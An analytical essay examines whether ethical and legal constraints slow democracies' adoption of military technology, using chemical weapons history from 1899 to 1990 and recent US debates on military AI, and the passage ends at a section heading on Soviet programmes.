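# Do ethical constraints slow democracies' adoption of military technology?

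## What is the claim, and how could history test it?

Democracies decide which weapons their armed forces may buy, and when soldiers may use them, through treaties, statutes, legal reviews, parliamentary votes and public argument. Officials and executives often complain that moral and legal scruples make democracies adopt new weapons later than their rivals do. The complaint now influences debates about artificial intelligence too, since a government that accepts it has reason to see each safety rule as an advantage for its adversaries.

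Whether ethical constraints slow democracies' adoption of military technology is largely a factual question, and the history of chemical weapons, landmines, cyber operations, armed drones and military AI offers evidence on it. In each case, democracies have argued about the ethics or legality of a weapon while deciding what to do with it. Delays are easy to find in that history, but their causes are harder to establish, mostly because key terms are used loosely.

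"Adoption" covers the whole path from a workable technology to regular use by forces: the decision to acquire, the contract, testing, fielding and use. A weapon can pass through most of these stages and then stop. In June 2007 the US military sent Iraq-based forces three armed Talon robots, which were remotely controlled and could aim at targets automatically. According to Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, troops reportedly never used them because the guns moved when they should not have. If adoption means delivery, the United States adopted these robots in 2007, but if it means use, a fault in the machines prevented their adoption.

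### Four claims in one

People who make the complaint tend to conflate four claims. One is that constraints slow acquisition. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made this claim in an AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. (The US Defense Department has also gone by that name since September 2025.) He told the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect match between an AI system's behavior and what people intend. The memorandum lists "blockers" to remove in data sharing, security authorizations, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring, which are mostly office procedures. Hegseth dealt with ethics under another heading, where he rejected "utopian idealism" and ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

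Another claim is that constraints slow use. On 2 March 2026, two days into the US air campaign against Iran, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at a Pentagon briefing (transcript in Iran Watch, 2026). Rules of engagement are commanders' orders on when and how their forces may use force. US forces start from standing rules, which commanders then tailor to the mission, the place and the threat. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), a Military.com article, gives strategy and the control of escalation equal weight with law in shaping these rules. It cites General Stanley McChrystal, who tightened the standards for air strikes in populated places in 2009, while he commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. Civilian deaths from airpower fell, and the article treats this as a military gain, because civilian deaths deprive troops of intelligence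 and help the enemy recruit. Commanders can therefore adopt a restrictive rule because they think it will help them win. Such rules also govern weapons that forces already have, so they delay adoption only if they keep a weapon out of regular use altogether.

Another part of the claim is that rivals without such constraints move faster. Palantir, which sells software to the US military, posted a manifesto in April 2026 drawn from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and a colleague. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, quotes its warning that adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about AI weapons. Pfaff, who teaches strategy and ethics at the US Army War College, made the same point six years earlier, arguing that adversaries without these ethical concerns carry on while Americans debate.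 His example is China's vow to lead the world in AI by 2030, but that ambition is not evidence of how fast anyone fields a weapon.

The last part of the claim is that the gap makes democracies less secure. Karp told the New York Times in August 2024 that adversaries "have a huge advantage" when the two sides have parity in technology but not in morals (reported in Fortune, 2024). He gave the example of a nuclear bomb, which he said the West is very unlikely to use but its adversaries might. But the nuclear powers on both sides adopted that weapon decades ago, so one can agree with Karp that unequal scruples are dangerous and still doubt that scruples slow adoption.

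Each of these statements can be true while the others are false. A legal review might add a month to a purchase that takes the rival two years longer anyway. A rival might field a weapon first because it spent more. And a weapon that arrives late may make no difference to any war. Many warnings about speed also have nothing to do with ethics. Tomer Atzili, who leads work on advanced AI in the US Navy's information office, was worried about slowness of any kind when he warned in early 2026 that "our adversaries are going to lap us" (MeriTalk, 2026).

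Officials who have worked in the same bureaucracy have denied that safety and speed conflict. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, argued in October 2024 that trustworthy systems would let the United States "move faster". He reasoned that "uncertainty breeds caution", so people hesitate to experiment with tools they do not trust (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). His evidence was an analogy with the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. Two former Defense Department officials, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy".

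Sullivan qualified his denial in the same speech, saying that rivals were unlikely to be bound by American principles, and Plumb and Horowitz grant that worries about military use of AI sometimes delay its spread. Their case is about the net effect, because a safeguard may lengthen testing but shorten the hesitation that follows. With the Talon robots, for example, more months of testing might have produced a gun that soldiers were willing to switch on.

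### What counts as a delay, and what causes it

Ethical constraints delay a technology only if it would have been adopted sooner without them, so a long wait is not enough to show delay. Laser-guided bombs were workable in the Vietnam era, well before they became central to US operations. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, attributes the lag to long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine, and does not list moral objection as a cause. The US Army took twelve years, from 2013 to 2025, to settle on a new fitness test, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Anyone who blames ethics for a ten-year weapons program has to allow for how slowly large militaries make even routine changes.

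Three types of delay matter for the claim. Legal delay comes from a treaty, a statute or a required legal review. Bureaucratic delay comes from procurement procedure, budgets, rivalry between offices or unclear authority, whether or not these have any moral content. Normative delay comes from moral objections by leaders, soldiers, parliaments, voters or company staff. Immature technology, lack of money and weak industry can also delay a weapon when none of these three is present.

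The legal step critics most often have in mind is the weapons review, a state's check that it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (text reproduced in SIPRI 2017). *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) explains that, under this wording, a review can either keep a weapon off the battlefield or attach conditions to its use.

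More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, cited by Buchan. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The U.S. Department of Defense (2017) told SIPRI in a questionnaire that an authorized attorney examines each intended purchase, that the military services follow no single procedure, and that the review is "one aspect of a much larger process" which lawyers support but do not lead.

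Legal and bureaucratic causes of delay are easy to confuse. Suppose a lawyer needs two weeks to review a missile, but the file waits ten weeks before the lawyer opens it. Those ten weeks come from staffing, and a second lawyer could remove most of them without changing any legal standard, yet a critic will blame the law for all twelve. Moral objections can also become legal ones. Voters come to loathe a weapon, parliament bans it, and twenty years later an official truthfully reports that the statute forbids the purchase. The obstacle is now a law that began as a moral objection, and how hard it will be to repeal depends on whether voters still object.

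Hegseth's memorandum offers only a rough way to sort these causes of delay. It set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive "non-statutory requirements", so anything the board can waive is not an act of Congress. But this does not separate ethics from paperwork. The American weapons review, for example, rests on department policy, although its content is law. A better question is what would have ended the delay. If more staff or a clearer chain of command would have ended it, the cause was bureaucratic. If only an amended law or treaty would have ended it, the cause was legal, and if legislators kept that law because they thought the weapon wrong, the underlying cause was normative.

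### The binding constraint

Even a real constraint may cause no delay. Suppose that contracting for a weapon takes 24 months and that testing, which cannot begin before the contract exists, takes another 12, so the weapon is ready after 36 months. Its legal review takes two months. If the review happens during testing, the weapon is still ready after 36 months, and abolishing the review would save no time. If testing must wait for the review, the total is 38 months, of which the review accounts for about 5 percent. Cutting the contracting time by a quarter would save six months.

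The binding constraint is the step that sets the finishing date, so removing any other step saves no time. Steps that run one after another each add their full length, but when steps overlap, the longest determines the total time. In the example, a review that runs alongside testing would have to last more than 12 months before it delayed the weapon. An official can therefore be right that lawyers spent two months on a weapon even if their review did not delay it.

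A short review can still cause a long delay, for two reasons. First, its result may delay a weapon more than the review itself does. If lawyers or safety testers find a fault that forces a redesign and six more months of trials, the weapon arrives six months later, and if they stop the weapon, the delay is permanent. Second, some weapons may need more than one review. A rifle needs only one, but software that keeps learning after its review may need another, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) discusses when a change should trigger one. If a developer replaces a model every three months and each version needs a 12-month check, the force will always be about four versions behind, even if the review office runs well.

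In 2026 the Defense Department came close to testing the idea directly. Hegseth's memorandum created the board to waive barriers and gave a set of priority AI projects six months to hold their first demonstrations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026) reports that the department missed that July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Kane and Chaudhry point to shortages that no waiver can fix, including engineers, computing power, usable data and the means to evaluate models. They add that a single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months. Because the department has not explained the missed deadline, its cause remains an inference. Still, the delay is what one would expect if the waived rules were not the binding constraint, or not the only one. Steckler, who sorts the obstacles to US military AI into eight overlapping groups,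 argues that the other impediments do not matter until engineers solve the technical problems.

### Four tests for each case

The easiest test is whether the delay started with the constraint and ended when the constraint was lifted, since checking this requires only dates. If a weapon was already stalled before a ban, the ban did not cause the stall. If a government repeals the ban and nothing happens for five years, something else was holding the weapon back. The test's weakness is that constraints rarely change alone. Steckler expects a total war against an equal power to lower most of the barriers at once, through more research money, shorter reviews and wider willingness to try new tools. A weapon that appears soon after a wartime repeal may therefore be a result of the extra money rather than the repeal.

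One way to test the claim is to look at the reasons people recorded at the time. The Defense Department described a small example from the First World War in its answers to SIPRI. Army lawyers had judged new armor-piercing ammunition lawful, but pilots hesitated to use it. According to the Army's own history, published in 1920, they feared German reprisals if they were captured. Someone who knew only about the legal review and the pilots' hesitation might blame the lawyers. Minutes, memoranda and budget papers deserve more trust than memoirs and speeches, whose writers already know the outcome.

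One test is whether states without the constraint moved faster than comparable states with it, meaning states with similar money, industry, threats and access to the technology. The protocol has 170 parties and there are fewer than 20 known reviewers, but comparing reviewers with non-reviewers may not be a fair test, because a state without a review procedure may also have no arms industry whose products it could review. The test also depends on whether the constrained state kept to its constraint. According to Pfaff's *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020), Britain and the United States backed an agreement in 1936 that navies must see to the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. In the Second World War both Germany and the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare, so the rule did not hold the United States back for long.

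One test is whether the force adopted a substitute. If it gave up one weapon and bought another that does the same job, it lost only the difference between the two, which may be small. If the substitute was in service before the ban, the generals may already have lost interest in the old weapon, and the ban would then have made little difference. If the substitute came afterwards, at great expense or with worse results, the constraint left the force worse off even if it always had a weapon for the job.

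These tests can disagree, and a case that passes only one of them is weak evidence. The choice of cases can also mislead. Historians study famous bans because they leave behind treaties, campaigns and speeches, while a weapon that lawyers cleared without dispute may leave only a memorandum. Anyone who draws only on the famous cases will find ethics at work in all of them, because ethical disputes made them famous. Business theory has had a similar problem. Critics charged that Clayton Christensen ignored cases that did not fit his theory of disruptive innovation, and a fund he ran on the theory closed within a year, as Pfaff notes.

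Officials' stated reasons need similar suspicion. An official who dislikes a weapon because it is expensive or threatens another service's budget may raise a moral objection instead because it sounds better. Moral and practical motives can also coincide. After the First World War, Britain sought an international ban on submarines. It could make a moral case in good faith, but it had also just suffered devastating losses of merchant ships to submarines, so we cannot tell from its speeches which consideration weighed more.

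There is also a bias toward overstating the effect of ethical constraints. A manager whose program is late has reason to blame the lawyers, and a company may gain by complaining that ethical constraints are too burdensome. After its employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to help find targets, and the work went to Palantir.

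## Did moral objections keep democracies from using poison gas?

Governments restricted poison gas before any army had made it work on a battlefield. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Schmidt (2017) points out in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that this pledge left large gaps, since it did not cover irritants, gas released by means other than projectiles, or shells that scattered shrapnel along with the gas. It also applied only in wars between its parties, and it lapsed if a state outside the agreement joined either side (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). Britain joined only on 30 August 1907 (UK Foreign Office, 1907), and the United States never did.

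Within months of the start of the First World War, both sides were using or studying chemical irritants. French troops fired tear gas from rifle grenades in August 1914, with little effect, and the British researched tear gas and sulfur dioxide, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. The Germans fired shells filled with irritants that October.

### Five months from Ypres to Loos

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened about 6,000 cylinders and let 160 tons of chlorine drift toward the Allied trenches. The figures come from the Western Front Association's *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas*. The German military considered the attack lawful because it had used cylinders, not projectiles.

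The next day Sir John French, who commanded the British army on the continent, asked London for similar weapons. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, replied that gas was against the rules of war and that he must consult the government before Britain would "fall to the level of the degraded Germans". This hesitation, the clearest moral one in the British record, was brief. Kitchener sent two scientists to France, who identified the gas. When one of them, the chemist Herbert Baker, reported back, Kitchener told him to "do his damnedest" to let Britain retaliate soon. On 26 April the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, told the king that the Germans had perhaps not broken "the literal terms" of the Hague agreement.

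The British released 150 tons of chlorine at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September, 156 days after Ypres. In between, they hired chemists, trained special gas units and moved thousands of cylinders to the front. Even if ministers had spent two weeks debating the ethics of retaliation, that would have been less than a tenth of the interval, and chemists could have prepared during the debate.

France's leaders decided within 48 hours of the Ypres attack to retaliate, with no real political debate, but France did not release its first chlorine cloud until mid-February 1916, almost ten months after the attack. It had imported its liquid chlorine from Germany before the war, and now had to buy it from Britain and Italy while it built its own plants. France hesitated less than Britain but took twice as long, which suggests that industrial capacity was the binding constraint.

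The law did delay one French weapon by about eight months. In June 1915 France ordered a limited number of shells filled with hydrocyanic acid, which is highly lethal, but the government postponed their use because firing them would obviously have violated the Hague declaration. In the meantime, French gunners fired shells filled with carbon tetrachloride, which proved so weak that the army soon dropped them. The gunners first used the hydrocyanic acid shells at Verdun in February 1916.

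The Allies took just as long to respond to later German gases, although ministers had by then accepted chemical weapons. Schmidt dates the first German use of phosgene, a much more toxic gas, to December 1915 and the Allied reply to June 1916, six months later. The British soon took the lead in some respects. In September 1916 they introduced the Livens projector, a buried steel tube that threw gas bombs into enemy lines, so troops did not have to wait for the right wind. Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, compares the change in attitudes to a verse by Alexander Pope about people who come to embrace a vice they once hated.

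The United States had never accepted the ban on gas projectiles, but it was still slow to organize for gas warfare. It entered World War I in April 1917 and founded its Chemical Warfare Service only in mid-1918. Its troops suffered disproportionately heavy gas casualties because they were poorly prepared.

If moral objections delayed the Allies' use of gas in this war, they probably did so before Ypres. Kitchener's reply suggests that British ministers would have balked at using lethal gas first. But Germany had accepted the same declaration and found a way around it. Germany also had the only large chemical industry among the three countries, so France would have lacked the chlorine for a first strike even without moral objections.

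### A promise not to go first

After the war, governments tried again to ban gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it set up no inspections and let states keep making the weapons. Britain and France were reluctant to accept even this, and their reservations turned it into a promise not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975.

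Research at Porton Down, the British gas establishment founded in 1916, almost stopped after the armistice, and members of Parliament questioned its cost. In May 1920, however, the Cabinet quietly accepted a committee's advice to speed up the work. The committee thought no one could study defense against gas without also studying attack. Porton had 23 scientists in 1922, 51 in 1925 and 152 by 1938. In 1936, when existing plants were making 20 tons of mustard gas a week, the government ordered a pilot plant to make an estimated 50 tons a week of a new agent.

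One moral limit did restrict this research. Britain had a prominent role in the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, and its officials were nervous about permitting experiments on people. Porton could not conduct breathing tests with toxic substances until war broke out in 1939. Schmidt does not say how much this slowed the program.

### Why armies held back after 1939

Britain and Germany promised each other in 1939 that they would not use gas first, but neither trusted the other to keep its word. During the war Britain made more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas and about 14,000 tons of phosgene and tear gas combined, yet neither country launched a gas attack on the other. Scholars have proposed four main explanations.

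The simplest explanation is fear of retaliation. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas*, argues that non-use was "entirely due to mutual deterrence" and that the Geneva Protocol had almost no effect. Consistent with his view, Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937, against opponents who had little ability to retaliate with gas.

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), think fear of retaliation cannot by itself explain why gas went unused, since it did not prevent incendiary raids on cities or submarine attacks on merchant ships. They argue that years of public condemnation had created a taboo against gas, so leaders saw using it first as a serious political step. They also cite wars in which countries held back from using gas even though the enemy could not retaliate, including the American campaign against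 Japan. The weakness of their argument is that it can be made to fit almost any evidence. If a general refuses to use gas because he fears retaliation, they can reply that he fears gas more than fire because of the taboo.

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, also compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments had condemned all three and wanted to limit them at the start of the war, but only the limit on gas survived. Legro attributes the difference to what each service believed about the right way to fight. German submariners had trained to attack trade, and British airmen believed in strategic bombing, but neither country's army liked gas, because it slowed movement and let civilian chemists interfere in military affairs. The British army gave responsibility for gas to the artillery, whose officers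 seemed more interested in their horses than in technical equipment.

His best evidence is how commanders handled accidents. In 1939 Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge at Jaslo and killed several German soldiers. The German generals assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and they stopped their own foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the harbor at Bari, Italy. The gas killed soldiers and civilians, and the Allies tried to cover up the accident. Commanders who wanted to use gas could have cited either incident as an excuse.

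This does not rule out fear of retaliation. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore Japanese gas attacks in China because it thought India was vulnerable. Legro replies that in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence that Japan had used gas.

Frederic Brown's 1968 history, *Chemical Warfare: A Study in Restraints*, emphasized that armies had not assimilated gas into their ordinary doctrine, training and supply, so commanders rarely saw it as a ready option. Schmidt doubts that poor preparation would have stopped the Allies if they had badly needed gas. Price and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared but argue that legal and moral opposition was the reason.

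If they are right, ethics slowed adoption in the full sense, which includes regular use. But the British government kept funding gas research throughout the 1930s, and Legro's account of the officers suggests that many would have disliked gas even if nobody had thought it immoral. Moral opposition seems to be one cause of the poor assimilation of gas, but its effect is hard to estimate.

### Churchill's request, July 1944

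On 6 July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study gas attacks on Germany. He told them he would use gas if it were a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it "absurd" to consider morality when everyone had used gas in the previous war, and compared changing views on such weapons to changes in the length of women's skirts. He wanted "sensible people" to study the question "in cold blood".

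The chiefs replied late that month. They judged that British and American stocks in Britain were large enough for a "formidable" attack. Bombers could drop phosgene on 1,000 tactical targets or 20 German cities, and mustard gas on 1,500 tactical targets or 60 cities. But the chiefs advised against it. Germany would retaliate, mainly against London, and might force Allied prisoners to work in contaminated areas. Gas might help the Allies break through in France, but it might also slow their advance and turn local people against them. General Hastings Ismay, Churchill's military adviser, added that the German government could control its population under gas attack more easily than the British government could.

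Lewis takes the report's complete omission of moral considerations as evidence that taboo was irrelevant. The omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because Churchill had told the chiefs to disregard morality. An officer with moral objections would have done better to write about the risks to London and the supply lines. Schmidt suggests that the chiefs, who wanted to keep gas out of the war, may have exaggerated their readiness for gas warfare in order to satisfy Churchill while they argued against using it.

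Churchill was unpersuaded but gave way on 29 July, complaining that he could not defeat "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He evidently saw moral opposition as a political obstacle, although the chiefs had not relied on it in their arguments. A Ministry of Information report from the flying-bomb period, published by MOI Digital, found that some people wanted to reply with gas but most seemed opposed, if only because reprisals might divert aircraft.

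The military case against using gas was probably sufficient by itself. The Allies were winning, and British cities had more to lose from a gas war than from the flying bombs. Bombers were already using explosives and incendiaries, and Legro reports that the air force trusted these weapons and did not want gas to displace them.

### Gas against Japan, 1945

Fear of retaliation was a much weaker restraint in the Pacific, since Japan had no comparable way to attack American cities. The military case for gas was also stronger. Time reported in 1945 that most military thinkers expected gas to save Allied lives if troops poured it into Japanese cave defenses. American troops had already fought through such defenses with flamethrowers instead, and Legro remarks that the Allies found it acceptable to burn soldiers alive in caves while some considered it illegitimate to gas them there. Neither military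 usefulness nor cruelty explains that distinction well. The distinction is the best evidence in this history that a moral rule specific to gas affected what a democracy did, although until May 1945 Americans also had to consider that a gas war might spread to Europe.

That month General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, asked President Truman to approve the first use of gas, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Horribles*. He did not propose using it against cities or large numbers of Japanese soldiers. openDemocracy describes a far bigger plan by the Chemical Warfare Service, involving thousands of tons of chemical agents, to support the invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands.

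Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall's case to argue that a weapons taboo can lose some of its hold on an individual when it conflicts with other norms. A commander's duty to protect his own soldiers is a likely example of such a norm. Ordinary soldiers were more cautious than Marshall. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyzes a 1944 survey of enlisted US soldiers in Hawaii, in which 24 percent favored using gas against Japan first and 67 percent favored it only in retaliation. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less supportive of using chemical weapons.

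Any of several recent changes might explain the timing of Marshall's request. Germany's surrender in May 1945 had ended the risk of a gas war in Europe. President Roosevelt, who had publicly renounced first use in 1943, had died in April. American losses on Okinawa were mounting. The United States never had to make a final choice between gas and a costly invasion, because Japan surrendered in August, before the landings planned for November. Schmidt adds that the invasion plans called for far more gas than the United States had in stock.

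### Nerve agents and the causes of delay

Germany did gain one major lead over the democracies, in nerve agents, which are far deadlier than mustard gas or phosgene. Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about them until the end of the war. Ethics is a poor explanation for this gap. Porton's scientists had spent two decades working on poisons, mainly mustard gas, while German chemists discovered the first nerve agent in the 1930s during research on insecticides. Germany was also under a stricter legal ban than its rivals, since the Treaty of Versailles forbade it to make or import poison gas at all, but it evaded the ban.

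Germany gained little from its lead in chemical weapons. Legro (2000) notes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of Germany's newest agents were not yet in deliverable form when the war began. Early victories with conventional weapons and a shortage of raw materials then made gas a lower priority, and the armed forces feared Allied retaliation.

The main causes of delay in acquiring gas were industrial. Chlorine supply delayed France in 1915, and equipping and training gas units took up most of Britain's five-month delay. Public distaste and tight budgets contributed to the pause at Porton after 1918, and the ban on breathing tests restrained research on moral grounds. But neither the pause nor the ban kept Britain from building a large stockpile.

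Moral objections had more influence on the use of gas, and they probably mattered more than the law. The United States also refrained from using gas, although the Geneva Protocol did not bind it. Britain was bound by the Protocol, but its generals were ready to break it in an emergency. According to The Herald, in June 1940, when a German invasion seemed close, the head of the British army, General Sir John Dill, urged his colleagues to abandon the Protocol and use gas in home defense even if Germany did not. The invasion never came, so nobody knows whether moral objections would have stopped him.

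## Did the United States lose ground when it stopped making chemical and biological weapons?

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and made no new chemical weapons for the next 18 years, while the Soviet Union kept making both. The episode is among those that best fit the claim that ethical constraints slow democracies down. The Association of the United States Army, an advocacy group for the service, argued in *The "Moral High Ground" of Chemical Weapons Has Been A Loser* (1986) that the halt had let the Soviets build an "enormous superiority" and left them little reason to negotiate a ban.

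### What Nixon decided in 1969

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the minutes of the 18 November 1969 meeting at which President Richard Nixon and his advisers debated whether to keep chemical and biological weapons. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep both. He said that the biological program cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

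Most of the others thought germs made poor weapons. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to incubate and a germ attack in reply another two, and that nobody knew how far an epidemic would spread. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, said biological weapons did not deter anyone. A briefing paper from Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, set out the argument that nuclear weapons already deterred a large germ attack. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs favored keeping only defensive research, and Wheeler conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about germs than about gas.

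Nobody in the minutes called the weapons immoral, but the advisers talked at length about public opinion. Laird had told Kissinger the evening before the meeting that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". When Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, he warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including harm to future generations. That is a moral reason and also a military one, since commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot control. Public disgust probably made the decision easier, but most of Nixon's government already thought the weapons useless.

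Nixon treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept a chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation. It renewed the American promise not to use lethal gas first and extended it to incapacitating chemicals, but it did not halt production. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Deterring Chemical War* attributes the halt to the Army, which stopped making its older munitions at about the same time to calm public alarm about environmental hazards. Thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near the Army's test site at Dugway, Utah, after a nerve agent trial.

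The Army also expected to have a better weapon soon, the binary shell. When DuBridge raised binary weapons at the 1969 meeting, Laird replied, "We are close to this." Older, "unitary" shells hold finished nerve agent, while a binary shell holds two canisters of less dangerous chemicals. The shock of firing breaks the discs between the canisters, and the chemicals mix in flight to form the nerve agent sarin. *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains that the Army could therefore store the canisters far apart.

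### A decade of votes

Laird was too optimistic. In the mid-1970s officials planned to start making binary artillery shells in 1976 or 1977, at a remaining cost of about $180 million, but production didn't begin until 1987. Politics delayed the shell by about ten years, not the full 18 years of the halt, because the Army was still developing it in the early years.

In 1975 the Army asked for money to build a plant for binary chemical weapons at Pine Bluff. Five years later it still had no plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chemical warfare plant advanced in House vote* (1980) reported that the House had voted to build it over the objections of President Carter's administration, which argued that doing so ran counter to US military policy. The Senate sided with the administration.

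The roles reversed under President Reagan, when he asked for binary weapons and the House refused three years in a row. The Senate approved them only because Vice President George Bush broke two ties in 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas* reported the first, in July, and put the sum at $130 million. NZPA-Reuter's *Cash for nerve gas* reported the second, a 46-46 vote in November. In June 1985 the House approved them by 229 to 196. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), it barred the Pentagon from spending the money in fiscal 1986 or 1987 and required the NATO allies' consent to deployment in Europe.

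Congress then revised the terms, blocking $21.7 million for the shell until October 1986 while the Pentagon met three conditions (Hamm 1986, *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal*). In August 1986 the House voted 210 to 209 to forbid procurement until 1 October 1987 (Voteview, *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 750*). Reagan certified on 19 October 1987 that he had met the legal requirements for production (index of the Congressional Record, in govinfo's *Chemical Warfare*). Production of the shell started within weeks of the date Congress allowed it, which is strong evidence that Congress had been what was delaying it.

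Members of Congress had several reasons for voting against binary weapons. Dante Fascell, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, listed them in a Christian Science Monitor article, *Laying Down the Chemical-Arms Sword*. He called the weapons "morally repugnant", but he also cited the auditors' criticisms, the allies' rejection, the cost and a lack of practical military value. In a 1986 editorial, the Los Angeles Times argued that production should wait until the Pentagon had solved its technical problems and produced the plan Congress required for destroying the old stockpile. It also warned against letting Moscow think that the American halt was permanent.

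With ties in the Senate and a one-vote margin in the House, the delay very likely depended on moral objections, and on most of the other objections too. Congress caused the delay by passing laws that withheld the money, partly for moral reasons.

The binary weapons Congress was delaying were also meant to replace old ones. A 1983 law, 50 U.S.C. § 1519a, required the president to certify that the military would disable one usable old shell for every binary shell or bomb it made. By delaying production, opponents kept the older and more dangerous munitions in service longer.

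### A faulty bomb and a missing chemical

Congress had less to do with the failure of the other main binary weapon, the Bigeye bomb, because the military would not have had a working bomb even if Congress had approved every request. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1986) found that the bomb did not meet its technical specifications and was not ready for production. GAO's *Bigeye Bomb* (1989) reported that the bomb had failed its accuracy and reliability tests, and that the delivery aircraft's computer could not calculate quickly enough when to release it.

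Industrial delays also held up the chemical shell after Congress had allowed it. The Marquardt Company of California began delivering one type of canister in February 1989, ten months later than its original contract required. A plant at Pine Bluff for one of the chemicals was due in October 1989 but was not ready until August 1990. By July 1990 the Army had paid out only $123.4 million of the $224.2 million Congress had appropriated for the shells since fiscal 1986.

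In January 1990 the Pentagon ran out of thionyl chloride, an ingredient of sarin that also goes into pesticides and plastics. The only two American firms that made enough of it, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, refused to sell. A Mobay spokesman told Time that it was "not ethical" to be involved with products that could end up in chemical weapons. Newsweek's *Defense* (1990) suggested that Mobay had another motive, because its German parent, Bayer, was under investigation for selling Iran equipment that could help make such weapons. The Pentagon considered using a 40-year-old law to force the firms to cooperate.

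It never had to decide, because on 1 June 1990 President Bush and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the requests for production money. The refusal had held up the program for about five months, but the program was also stuck for other reasons. Congress had made that year's $47 million depend on Marquardt clearing its backlog by October, and the auditors found that Marquardt did not have the capacity.

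### How large was the gap?

By 1990 the United States acknowledged having about 25,000 tons of chemical weapons and the Soviet Union 50,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. American intelligence agencies believed the Soviet figure was much too low. The halt was not the only cause of this gap. Wheeler already thought in 1969 that the Soviets were ahead, although Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, planned to tell the same meeting that knowledge of their capabilities was "very limited".

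The American stockpile was still large enough by the military's own standard. In the mid-1970s it held about 22,400 tons of usable agent, and the Joint Chiefs had estimated that they needed 18,000 to 20,000. But almost half of it was in bulk containers and could not be fired. About 8,300 tons, some of it in those containers, was mustard gas, which freezes at 57°F and is of limited use in a European winter. Only 440 tons were in West Germany, at a single site, enough to supply four to seven American divisions for about a week.

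Officials estimated that filling munitions from the bulk containers at two depots would cost $200 million to $400 million and require no new agent. The Army never did this on that scale. The nerve agent at one of the depots, in Newport, Indiana, was still in bulk containers when workers began destroying it in 2005. Congress might have objected to filling shells too, but the military's choice not to press for it suggests that chemical weapons were also a low priority for the military itself.

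### What the Soviet Union built

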